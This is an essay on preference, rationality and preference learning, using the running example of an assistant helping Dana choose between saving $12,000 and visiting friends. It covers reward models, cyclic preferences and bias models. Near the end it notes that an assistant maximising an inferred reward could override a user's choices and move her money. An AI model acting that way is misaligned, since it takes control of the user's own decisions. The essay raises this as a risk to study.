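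The philosopher Eric Sampson objects that there may be more than one way to idealise a person. Theories of this kind assume that anyone with irrational attitudes would arrive at one particular rational set if they were idealised. Dana's savings case shows why this is doubtful. If there is no bonus, a coherent and fully informed Dana could travel less and save, or she could give up the plan and keep visiting her friends.

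Sampson thinks defenders can explain how Dana could still have reasons when her idealised selves disagree, but can't explain how strong those reasons are. Suppose one idealised Dana would rate the deposits 9 out of 10 in importance and the other 2. Averaging the ratings assumes the two count equally, and nothing in Dana's actual attitudes supports that.

Smith has come to a similar conclusion about his own argument in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people would converge on the same intrinsic desires. He now calls it a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments and makes his own views as coherent as he can, but one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, and so they desire different things. We couldn't say which of them reasoned from bad premises without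 already knowing what is worth desiring. Smith now looks for an answer in the nature of agency instead.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* adds a problem it calls passivity. If Dana assumes that a hypothetical self has already settled her values, she can only try to discover them. But choosing between security and friendship may partly mean deciding what kind of person to be. If an assistant told her what an idealised Dana would choose, it would hide that decision from her.

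These objections hardly affect the bonus case, because any plausible way of idealising Dana would include telling her about the $7,200. An assistant's advice is much harder to justify when it depends on a particular way of making her coherent.

### Desires that seem to give no reason

Warren Quinn's objection concerns ultimate desires that don't rest on a mistake. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn argued that this urge gives him no reason to turn the radios on. In Quinn's view, a desire can make sense of an action only if the person sees something good about what he wants.

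Under the Humean test, the man's urge to turn on radios isn't a mistake. He isn't wrong about what radios are or how they work, and he has no further goal that turning them on fails to serve. An assistant that followed the test would classify the urge as an ultimate preference and might help him find more radios.

Mark Schroeder's version of the Humean view provides two replies. In his standard case, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. But Schroeder thinks a desire involves more than a tendency to act. It also directs a person's attention, so that certain facts strike him as counting in favour of what he might do. One reply is therefore that if nothing about radios strikes Quinn's man this way, he doesn't have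 a desire at all.

If the man does have a desire, the Humean can say that it gives him a reason, but a very weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Schroeder and Joseph Raz the suggestion that mentioning a reason sounds wrong when other reasons vastly outweigh it, because there is usually no point in doing so. It may therefore sound false that the man has a reason to turn on radios even if it is true. Other philosophers reject this explanation, and it seems less convincing when he has nothing better to do and the radio is within reach.

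Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss an example of a wicked end, adapted from Stephen Darwall, in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If all reasons depend on desires, Jo seems to have a strong reason to use one. Darwall replied, as Broome later did, that Jo's incoherence doesn't create such a reason. The case shows that finding no factual mistake in a preference doesn't give an assistant a reason to help satisfy it. If Jo were wrong about the cleaver, the Humean test would identify that belief as the mistake, but an assistant should not correct it.

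Schroeder's reply to Quinn also makes the Humean view harder to use as a procedure. If the strength of a reason depended on the strength of the desire behind it, the man's overwhelming urge would give him a strong reason. Schroeder avoids this result by denying that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is. On his view, it depends on how much weight it is correct to give that reason when deliberating. So an assistant that knew exactly how much Dana wanted to travel and how much she wanted to save would still have to judge how much weight each desire deserves.

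## The reasons-first test: revise the attitude with the weakest support

The reasons-first account starts from how much weight Dana's reasons deserve. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, two of its leading defenders, hold that being rational consists in responding correctly to one's reasons. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* groups them with Niko Kolodny and Joseph Raz as "reasons-first". Kiesewetter and Lord deny that there is a basic requirement to be coherent, so they don't have to say why anyone should care about coherence as such, but they must still explain why incoherence seems irrational.

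Kiesewetter's explanation is that when someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must lack enough support from the person's reasons, whatever their situation. For example, no evidence could justify both the belief that the bank is open and the belief that it is closed. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that this makes incoherence a different failure from merely having a badly supported belief. Someone who overestimates the evidence that the Orioles will win today's baseball game has a badly supported belief, but needn't be incoherent.

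Which attitude is badly supported can vary from one situation to another. If two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong. Finding out which to reset requires checking the time elsewhere, and both may turn out to be wrong. Similarly, an assistant can tell from Dana's attitudes that something needs to change, but it has to look at her reasons to find out what.

### Two sets of facts about Dana

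Suppose Dana intends to save $12,000 this year and correctly believes that this takes $1,000 a month, but doesn't intend to make the deposits. In one version of the case, her job might end in December, she has almost nothing in the bank, and her friends come to stay with her every summer anyway. In another, she already has eight months' expenses saved. She had planned to save the $12,000 for a car, but has since moved next to a train station, and a close friend is having chemotherapy in another city.

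| | Her job ends in December | She no longer needs the car |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to save $12,000 | Well supported | Badly supported |
| Belief that this takes $1,000 a month | Well supported | Well supported |
| Lack of an intention to make the deposits | Badly supported | Well supported |
| Repair | Start the deposits | Drop the plan |

Dana's three attitudes are the same in both cases, so the structural account can't explain why the repairs should differ. A Humean assistant might still find the right repair by asking what she wants the money for. The reasons-first assistant also asks whether she has good reason to want it.

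To apply the test, an assistant checks whether each attitude has enough support. It doesn't need to rank all three on one scale, which would be difficult because evidence for a belief is hard to compare with reasons for a plan. More than one attitude can fail. If Dana no longer needs the car and has also misread her payslip, correcting the $1,000 figure might make her attitudes coherent but leave her with a pointless plan. An assistant that stopped as soon as her attitudes were coherent would miss this.

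The account also handles wicked ends better than the Humean test does. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay but doesn't intend to use the cleaver. Jo has decisive reasons against the killing, so the intention to kill is the attitude to revise.

### The supermarket and the bicycle

Way's *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* sets out the usual argument that means-end incoherence guarantees a mistake. The argument relies on the transmission principle for necessary means, which implies that any reason Dana has to save $12,000 gives her at least as strong a reason to make the deposits.

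Suppose her belief about the deposits is true and well supported. If her reasons require her to save, they also require her to make the deposits, so her mistake is that she doesn't intend to make them. If her reasons count decisively against saving, her mistake is planning to save. But if her reasons permit her to save without requiring it, the argument doesn't identify any mistake.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate this objection with someone whose evidence shows that they can get to the supermarket only by getting on their bike. Their reasons permit them to go but don't require it, so they are also permitted not to get on the bike. They intend to go, believe they must get on the bike to do so, and don't intend to get on it. Each attitude is acceptable by itself, but the combination is irrational.

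Such cases are very common, as Way emphasises. Someone choosing between identical packets of cereal has equal reasons for each. Someone choosing between law school and graduate school in philosophy may have reasons that aren't equal but don't outweigh each other either. Someone with money for a holiday may be free to take the holiday or give the money to charity. Dana's choice between savings and friends could easily be another such case.

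*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) also argues that when people have several permissible options, their reasons for the means don't come only from their reasons for the end. If they did, people would often have reasons to take steps towards ends they don't intend to pursue. Dana may have good enough reason to learn Portuguese, but if she doesn't intend to, it would be odd to say that she has an equally good reason to buy a textbook.

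The guarantee is more plausible for akrasia. Suppose Dana believes that she ought to stay at home this month but doesn't intend to. If the belief is badly supported, the belief is her mistake. If it is well supported, Way argues, she probably ought to stay, and her mistake is not intending to. This assumes that people can't have a well-supported but false belief about what they ought to do. Way defends the assumption on the grounds that reasons are supposed to guide people, which they could hardly do if strong evidence about what to do misled them. An assistant therefore has firmer grounds for looking for a mistake when Dana says she ought to stay at home than when she has merely planned to save.

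### Whether intending something changes the reasons

Kolodny has offered more than one reply to the objection. In earlier work, he argued that people who are means-end incoherent should give up the end, because an intention is pointless if it makes success no more likely. Intending to save without intending to make the deposits seems pointless for this reason. Way objects that people can sometimes resolve the incoherence by taking the means instead. It would be strange if Dana had to abandon a good plan just because she hadn't yet decided to carry it out.

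Another reply is that forming an intention adds a reason to pursue the end. Kolodny later suggested that the intention makes the end easier to achieve, much as walking a few steps towards a shop makes it easier to reach. This could settle a choice between two equally good options, but not between options Dana can't rank, because a small extra reason to save would leave her as undecided as free breakfasts in Lisbon did.

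John Brunero and Kolodny have also argued that an intention strengthens the reasons for the means. Suppose a deposit in March helps Dana only if she makes all the later ones, which she would do 80 percent of the time with a plan and 10 percent of the time without one. The plan then makes the March deposit eight times as likely to be useful. But Way points out that some alternatives work in a single step. Someone who intends to take a holiday might be able to press a button that instantly gives the money to charity instead. The button always works, whatever they intend, so intending to travel doesn't give them more reason to book a ticket than to press the button. They are still incoherent if they intend to travel and know they must book a ticket, but don't intend to book one.

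Lord agrees that intentions can change a person's reasons, and he applies this idea to incompatible intentions. He suggests that once someone intends to go to law school, their reasons to intend to go to graduate school become weaker, and it would be irrational to intend both. To let them change their mind, he says that the attractions of graduate school still count at full strength against intending to go to law school. Way argues in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?* that these two claims are inconsistent. The attractions of graduate school count against law school only because they support going to graduate school instead. If they now give weaker support to intending to go to graduate school, they should also count less against intending to go to law school.

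Kiesewetter's own reply is that keeping a plan one won't carry out risks wasting resources. Even a small risk could be enough to count against the plan, since a plan she won't carry out does little for her. This seems better than adding a small reason to save, but it has the same problem as Kolodny's earlier reply, because it counts against the plan even when starting the deposits would be just as sensible as dropping it.

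The same objection arises for degrees of belief. Suppose Dana's evidence permits her to be 60 or 61 percent confident that she will get a bonus. It also permits her to be 40 or 39 percent confident that she won't. If she is 61 percent confident that she will and 40 percent confident that she won't, her evidence permits each number, but they add up to 101 percent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe two replies. One is that evidence never permits more than one degree of confidence. The other is that it permits a range, such as "about 60 percent", instead of several exact numbers.

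None of these replies clearly covers every case. This matters less for an assistant than for the theory. If Dana's reasons permit both saving and not saving, neither her plan nor her reluctance to make deposits is a mistake for the assistant to correct. The assistant can tell her that she can't have the $12,000 without the deposits, and that either choice would be reasonable.

### Irrational and uninformed preferences

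A preference can go against a person's reasons without being irrational. In Broome's example, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she wants to. Broome takes such cases to show that rationality can't consist in responding to reasons, because Lois's reasons depend on the fish while her rationality depends only on her mind.

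Kiesewetter and Lord reply that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons they possess, roughly those that are available to them. The salmonella gives Lois a reason not to eat the fish, but she doesn't possess that reason, so eating it may be perfectly rational. Lord adds that possessing a reason requires being able to use it. A user might know that a loan charges compound interest without knowing how this bears on which debt to pay first. An assistant would then have to explain how the interest affects that choice, because displaying the rate wouldn't help.

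A preference is irrational if it doesn't fit the reasons the user has, and uninformed if it fits those reasons but would change if the user knew more. Both kinds can be mistakes. If only the assistant has read the email about Dana's bonus, her belief that she needs $1,000 a month is false but reasonable, so the assistant shouldn't suggest that she has reasoned badly.

Philosophers disagree about which facts determine what a person ought to do. Objectivists say all the facts do, and perspectivists say only those within the person's reach. Way describes a choice that favours perspectivism. Envelope A contains £70, and one of B and C contains £100 while the other is empty. Someone who doesn't know which of B and C holds the £100 should take A, even though they know it isn't the best envelope. The way people give advice favours objectivism, because advisers normally use the facts as they understand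 them, including facts that the person they are advising doesn't know.

An assistant can often avoid this dispute by sharing what it knows. If it has seen that envelope B contains the £100, it can say so, and then both views favour B. The dispute matters more when the assistant has to act before it can explain. In an example from Judith Thomson, flipping a light switch will electrocute a neighbour through a series of coincidences that no one could have foreseen. A person who comes home and flips the switch is acting rationally. But a home assistant that knew of the danger should leave the light off, even if its user reasonably believes the switch is safe.

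Lord, a perspectivist, holds that both what people ought to do and what is rational for them to do depend on the reasons they possess. Way objects with the case of a doctor who can give a patient only one of two drugs. Drug A would save the patient's life, while drug B would only relieve the pain. The doctor can't give drug A, but she doesn't know this, and her evidence suggests that she can. Way thinks that she ought to give drug B, but that it would be irrational for her to choose it. If he is right, a person can possess all the relevant reasons and still be mistaken about what they can do. For an assistant, this means that a user's choice may need correcting only because the option is no longer available.

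Dana will often know things that the assistant doesn't. If she hasn't mentioned her friend's chemotherapy, her preference for the trips will look badly supported to the assistant even though she has good reasons for it. Whether her preference is rational depends on the reasons she has, so the assistant can't judge it from its own information alone.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

On the reasons-first account, a preference can also be a mistake when it conflicts with nothing else the person wants or believes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday Indifference.

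Suppose this man asks his assistant to move a dental operation from Wednesday, when the dentist has an anaesthetic, to Tuesday, when she has none. A Humean assistant would check his beliefs. He knows that there will be no anaesthetic, that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will hate it. He doesn't want the change for the sake of anything else. His preferences when he asks are coherent, so by the Humean test he isn't making a mistake.

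On Parfit's view, the agony of the operation is a strong reason to avoid it, and the day of the week makes no difference. The man's reasons therefore don't support his preference, even though it is an ultimate one. Because there is no incoherence here, this result doesn't depend on the guarantee claim, but on the assumption that some reasons don't come from a person's desires. Someone who accepted the reasons-first account of rationality but held that all reasons come from present desires would lose this advantage over Hume.

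Humeans could count the man's future desire to be free of pain, but they would have to explain why a desire he doesn't have yet should count now. They could also require ultimate desires to be suitably general, as Michael Smith's earlier work does, but this goes beyond anything in Hume. Or they could agree with the philosopher Sharon Street, who argued in 2009 that a fully coherent person of this kind would not be making a mistake. In her view, this seems implausible largely because we haven't imagined such a person in enough detail.

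Most people will probably side with Parfit, and an assistant that booked the Tuesday operation without comment would seem badly designed. But the example is unusually easy because hardly anyone thinks the day of the week matters. If Dana cares less about her finances in five years than about this summer, many people would call her short-sighted, and others would say she is enjoying her life while she can.

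### Judging someone else's reasons

The reasons-first test identifies which attitude to revise when coherence alone doesn't. To apply it, the assistant has to judge how well Dana's reasons support saving and travelling, and thoughtful people could disagree about this even if they knew all the facts. A financial planner might think anyone without six months' expenses in the bank ought to save, while one of Dana's friends might think nobody should miss a year of friendship for $12,000.

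The reasons-first test is easiest to apply to beliefs about means, where the assistant can check payslips and bank records. But the Humean test already covers those beliefs. The reasons-first test adds most when the assistant uses it to judge ultimate ends, and except in extreme cases like Parfit's, those judgments are the hardest for it to defend to someone who disagrees.

Raz thought that reason usually permits people to choose any of several options. If so, an assistant applying the test correctly should rarely find that a user's ends are mistaken. If it finds many such mistakes, that is evidence that it is treating its own preferences, or its developers', as requirements of reason.

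The assistant can also misunderstand what kind of reason someone has. Sylvan gives the example of valuing a scarf because a friend gave it to you, even though you have warmer ones. You don't value the scarf as a means to anything. Dana may likewise travel because visiting is part of being a good friend to someone who is ill. An assistant that saw the visits as a means of keeping in touch might conclude that free video calls would work just as well, and that her reasons for travelling were weak.

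### Standards for a good assistant

Two proposals in AI alignment share the idea that preferences depend on reasons, though neither relies on the guarantee claim. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors observe that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They suggest that AI systems could reason about which are acceptable using formal methods such as argumentation frameworks. An argumentation framework records which arguments in a set attack which others, then works out which can be accepted together.

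Suppose one argument is that Dana should save because her job ends in December, and another is that she should travel because her friend is ill. If each attacks the other and nothing else is relevant, there are two acceptable positions, one for saving and one for travelling. If the assistant then learns that the friend is moving to Dana's town next week, this new argument defeats the one for travelling, leaving saving as the only acceptable position. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors think it may be crucial to keep several acceptable positions open when the arguments don't settle the matter. But people still have to decide which arguments to include and which defeat others, so they may still disagree about Dana's reasons.

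Their main proposal is to align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest four:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user prefers.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the user make an informed choice without deciding which option is best.
- It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
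- It respects the preferences and values of other people.

These standards separate two parts of Dana's request. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors list travel planning among the tasks for which people can usually weigh things like cost and comfort against each other, so the assistant can look for the best flight. Friends and financial security are harder to weigh against each other. For that choice, the assistant would show her how the trips affect her savings, ask what matters to her about each, and book the trips if she still wanted them.

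This approach makes it less important for the assistant to be right about Dana's reasons, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on whether she should save. The assistant still has to recognise which choices are hard, because if it thought the case for saving was obvious, it might stop treating the decision as hers to weigh.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They argue that a list of preferences can't distinguish someone who puts career before relationships out of ambition from someone who does so under social pressure. They also object to stating values as plain text, such as "be helpful", because an AI system must then work out what the words require in each new situation.

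One of their main examples is the method from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which treats values as the things people pay attention to when making a meaningful choice, and excludes those that are only a means to something else. Participants discussed with a language model how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some at first wanted it to tell her not to, as the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and on how the choice related to her faith. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair.

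That is good evidence that people will accept the method, but it doesn't show that the values it finds are better supported by reasons. The model's questions could have influenced the answers as well as clarified them.

Edelman and colleagues also describe how people might improve their values without someone else deciding what is good for them. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one. When two values conflict, a more comprehensive value may explain when each should take priority. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Like the reasons-first test, this account allows that people can be mistaken about ends, but the improvement has to make sense from the person's own point of view.

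For individual users, they imagine "value-stewardship agents". If someone mentions healthy living, such an agent might ask whether they care about vitality and enjoying exercise before optimising their blood tests. With Dana, it would ask what the $12,000 and the trips mean to her. She might say that she wants never to depend on her parents again, and to be there when her friends are in trouble. The savings target would then be a means to independence, and the monthly schedule a means to being a good friend, so the agent could suggest changing both. If she has $1,000 a month for saving and travel together, it could propose a $600 trip every three months instead of the monthly bookings she asked for, and she would reach $12,000 in fifteen months.

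The plan might suit Dana very well, but the agent could misread her because of the rule that values can't be merely instrumental. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of what the rule excludes. If Dana values having money in the bank for its own sake, the agent might keep looking for a deeper value behind it and discount what she told it.

They describe the thick-models approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also leave open how to tell whether an agent is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them. In Dana's case, that would mean finding out whether she had always wanted independence or adopted the idea because the agent's questions suggested it.

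## How preference-learning methods decide which choices are errors

An assistant can also learn Dana's preferences from a long record of her choices, without asking what any of them means to her. Her choices won't be perfectly consistent, so the learning method needs an error model, which is an assumption about how often and in what ways people fail to choose what they prefer. Developers usually pick the error model before seeing any of her choices, and it largely determines which choices the assistant treats as mistakes.

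### One cycle and two error models

Suppose the assistant asks Dana to choose between a trip, a laptop and $600 in savings, two at a time, and offers each pair ten times over several months. She picks the trip over the laptop 8 times, the laptop over the savings 7 times, and the savings over the trip 6 times, so her majority choices form a cycle.

To break the cycle, the assistant can look for the ranking closest to her choices, as Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) propose in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. For each choice, their swaps index counts the available options that the ranking places above the one she chose. With only two options, the count is 1 if the choice contradicts the ranking and 0 if it doesn't, so the assistant can just count the choices that contradict the ranking.

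| Ranking, best first | Trip or laptop | Laptop or savings | Savings or trip | Contradicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

Ranking the trip first, the laptop second and the savings third contradicts the fewest of Dana's choices. An assistant using this method would class her majority preference for the savings over the trip as an error, because that majority is the narrowest. This is sensible if her errors are random slips, but the method doesn't account for how she made each choice. If she chose between the trip and the laptop on a whim, but checked her bank balance whenever she chose between the trip and the savings, the method would discard her most careful judgment.

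Researchers who train language models on human comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents as part of the standard framework. It gives each option a strength *s* and predicts that

P(A over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The reward that a language model learns to pursue is the logarithm of this strength. For Dana's choices, the best-fitting strengths are 1.5 for the trip and 1 each for the laptop and the savings. These strengths predict that the trip will win 6 times out of 10 against either the laptop or the savings, and that the laptop and the savings will each win 5 of their 10 comparisons with each other. The predicted totals are 12 wins for the trip and 9 for each of the others, which matches her record.

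Bradley-Terry therefore also puts the trip first, but it rates the laptop and the savings equally, even though Dana picked the laptop over the savings 7 times out of 10. When every pair comes up equally often, only the options' total wins affect their estimated strengths, and the model attributes everything else to chance.

If all three majorities in the cycle were 7 out of 10, three rankings would tie, each contradicting 13 choices and treating a different majority as the error. Bradley-Terry would give all three options the same score, as if Dana didn't care which she got.

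Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one. Several common models of error, including random slips, meet this condition. It can fail when people often overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers choosing from a budget, and also find that some models of behaviour violate the condition. Dana's recorded choices don't meet it under any ranking of her options, though she may have chosen the savings in a narrow majority of cases by chance.

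Apesteguia and Ballester recommend caution when the index is high. Dana's is 11/30, or about 0.37. If she had followed the same cycle every time, it would be 10/30, or about 0.33. That lower score would count as slightly more consistent, even though a perfectly stable cycle is much harder to explain as random error.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Dana chose each option over each of the others at least twice, so this rule ranks no option above another and treats none of her choices as errors.

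### Whether the cycle is more than noise

If Dana had no preference between the trip and the savings and picked at random, she would still have about a 38 percent chance of choosing the savings at least 6 times out of 10. Choosing the savings 6 times out of 10 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that she prefers them. If she picked at random 100 times, her chance of choosing the savings at least 60 times would be about 3 percent.

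The cycle looks less like noise under Bradley-Terry. Dana followed the direction of the cycle in 21 of her 30 choices. The fitted strengths predict 15, and a total at least as far from 15 as hers would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The first calculation allows her to be erratic about one pair and steady about the others, but under Bradley-Terry her error rate depends on how far apart two options are. If she prefers the trip to the laptop and the laptop to the savings, she should choose the trip over the savings most consistently. The assistant therefore has to decide what kind of noise to expect before it can judge whether the cycle is noise.

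A preference-learning method has to assume something about how a person compares options that fall short of her ideal. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, by Amster, Akirav and colleagues, gives the example of a voter who would ideally split a public budget 50, 30 and 20 between three issues, but has to choose between (41, 30, 29), (43, 40, 17) and (43, 26, 31). The first is closest to the ideal if we add up the differences, and the second is closest if we add up their squares. The third is best if we judge each budget by the issue that gets the smallest share of its ideal amount. Any of these choices could look like an error to an observer who assumed the wrong formula.

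Amster and colleagues polled people in Israel on choices between budgets and found that none of five standard formulas consistently predicted what most participants chose. Allowing for up to 20 percent noise helped some formulas but left most of the remaining inconsistencies unexplained. Yet nearly 90 percent of participants gave answers that fit a much looser assumption, that a budget gets worse as it moves away from their ideal. Many of the apparent errors were therefore probably preferences that the formulas described wrongly.

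Violations of consistency can be minor. In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculated how much money a trader could extract from shoppers whose food purchases were inconsistent. They found many violations, but most involved small sums, and they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational and the data contained errors.

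People may also reverse a choice because they are indifferent between the options. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people choose from 15 sets of lotteries five times each, and let them avoid choosing at a small expected cost. About a quarter chose consistently once the analysis allowed for indifference, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two lotteries. An assistant that treated their reversals as errors would have misjudged some of the most consistent participants.

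But indifference can be used to explain too much. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that reading every inconsistency this way would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou also found that the share of people who chose consistently within a round nearly doubled between the first round and the last, to 57.5 percent, without any feedback. An assistant therefore has some reason to give more weight to later choices between unfamiliar options.

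### Reward models that keep the cycle

Several recent papers on training language models treat cycles as information. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a single reward score can't represent a cycle, since A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes matter most in different comparisons. Dana might compare the trip and the laptop by enjoyment, the laptop and the savings by how soon she could use them, and the savings and the trip by how responsible each choice seems.

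However, a cycle in training data may come from combining several people's preferences. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses as a problem for training on feedback from several evaluators. Treating one of these majorities as an error would mean overruling two people who have made no mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that Bradley-Terry can act as a hidden rule for weighing different people's interests.

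Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose a reward model that splits each comparison into two parts. One is a difference between ordinary scores, which produces a ranking, and the other captures cycles. The idea is easy to apply to Dana's choices by hand:

1. Take the logarithm of the odds for each majority. This gives ln(8/2) = 1.39 for the trip over the laptop, ln(7/3) = 0.85 for the laptop over the savings, and ln(6/4) = 0.41 for the savings over the trip.
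2. Average the three numbers. The result, 0.88, is the cyclic part.
3. Subtract it from each number. This leaves 0.51, −0.03 and −0.47, which fit a ranking with the trip first and the other two almost level.

The cyclic part is larger than any of the remainders, so a method that keeps only the ranking loses much of the pattern in her choices. If every majority were 7 out of 10, the remainders would all be zero and the pattern entirely cyclic.

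Huang and colleagues tested their method on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models pick the best of several answers. They report an average score of 57.6 percent with one small language model, compared with 55.9 percent for Bradley-Terry. With a larger model, the scores were 71.0 and 70.1 percent. These gains are modest and could come from something other than cycles. To test cycles directly, the researchers constructed artificial ones from existing ratings. The model learned them, but this doesn't show how often real people have cyclic preferences. The two parts also didn't separate cleanly in practice, since the cyclic part seems to have picked up some of the ranking.

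A system that keeps the cycle still has to choose what to offer. One approach treats the choice as a game and looks for a random mix of options that no single option beats more than half the time. For Dana, this means offering the savings half the time, the trip a third of the time and the laptop a sixth of the time. That may be a reasonable way for a chatbot to vary its answers when its users disagree, but it seems a poor way to spend one person's money, because Dana would get a lottery without having decided anything.

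### Why behaviour alone can't identify the errors

Every method so far assumes that people's choices mostly point towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour at all, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

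| What Dana wants | How she plans | What her trips are |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | She behaves as she does whatever she wants | Neither a value nor a mistake |
| To do exactly what she does: each of her actual actions has a reward of 1, and all others 0 | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A value |
| To avoid exactly what she does: each of her actual actions has a reward of −1, and all others 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | A mistake |

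More data wouldn't help, because all three pairs predict the same actions in every situation. Dana's cycle has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the assistant assumed that she usually picks the option she likes less, it would conclude that her ranking was savings, laptop, trip and find the same 11 exceptions as before.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't identify the correct one. Any pair that fits Dana's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines of code to the program for the behaviour, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.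 Reversing both the reward and the planner of the correct pair also adds very little code, and gives an equally good fit in which Dana wants the opposite.

A realistic account of Dana would be longer because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody can write down the realistic account and measure its length. But the paper's proofs already show that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of Dana from its reverse.

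People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An assistant needs such assumptions too, even if it asks Dana what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that people's considered statements are usually sincere. That is a very good assumption, but the data alone can't establish it.

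The paper illustrates this with a poker player called Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may think her cards are better and want to win money, or she may think Bob's are better and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her move is the same either way. An observer who could read her thought process might be able to tell which, but only if they knew what its parts stood for.

An assistant that is confident about its assumptions may also become too willing to take over. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which only maximises an irrational person's inferred reward would gain by overriding her choices. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet account for self-determination. If Dana's assistant concluded that she wanted the $12,000 and was bad at saving, nothing in such a calculation would stop the assistant from moving her money.

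### Present bias and the long-run view

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to model biases that psychologists have already documented. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. In their model, a reward that is *d* days away loses value according to the formula

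value now = reward / (1 + *kd*)

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so from a distance the same person prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

The model distinguishes naive people, who don't expect to change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

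The method then infers preferences, beliefs and biases from behaviour. In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and took a detour to a café once. A standard model infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because someone who avoids temptation would have a reason to take the detour. So people can prefer the option they choose less often. The swaps index can't produce that result when there are only two options, because it then always ranks the more frequent choice first.

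The researchers showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this isn't clearly more than half. In another experiment, people favoured temptation as the explanation for Alice's stop at the donut shop, but they had already seen evidence that she liked the café. Without that evidence, they more often suggested that she didn't know about a closer shop or liked the second shop better.

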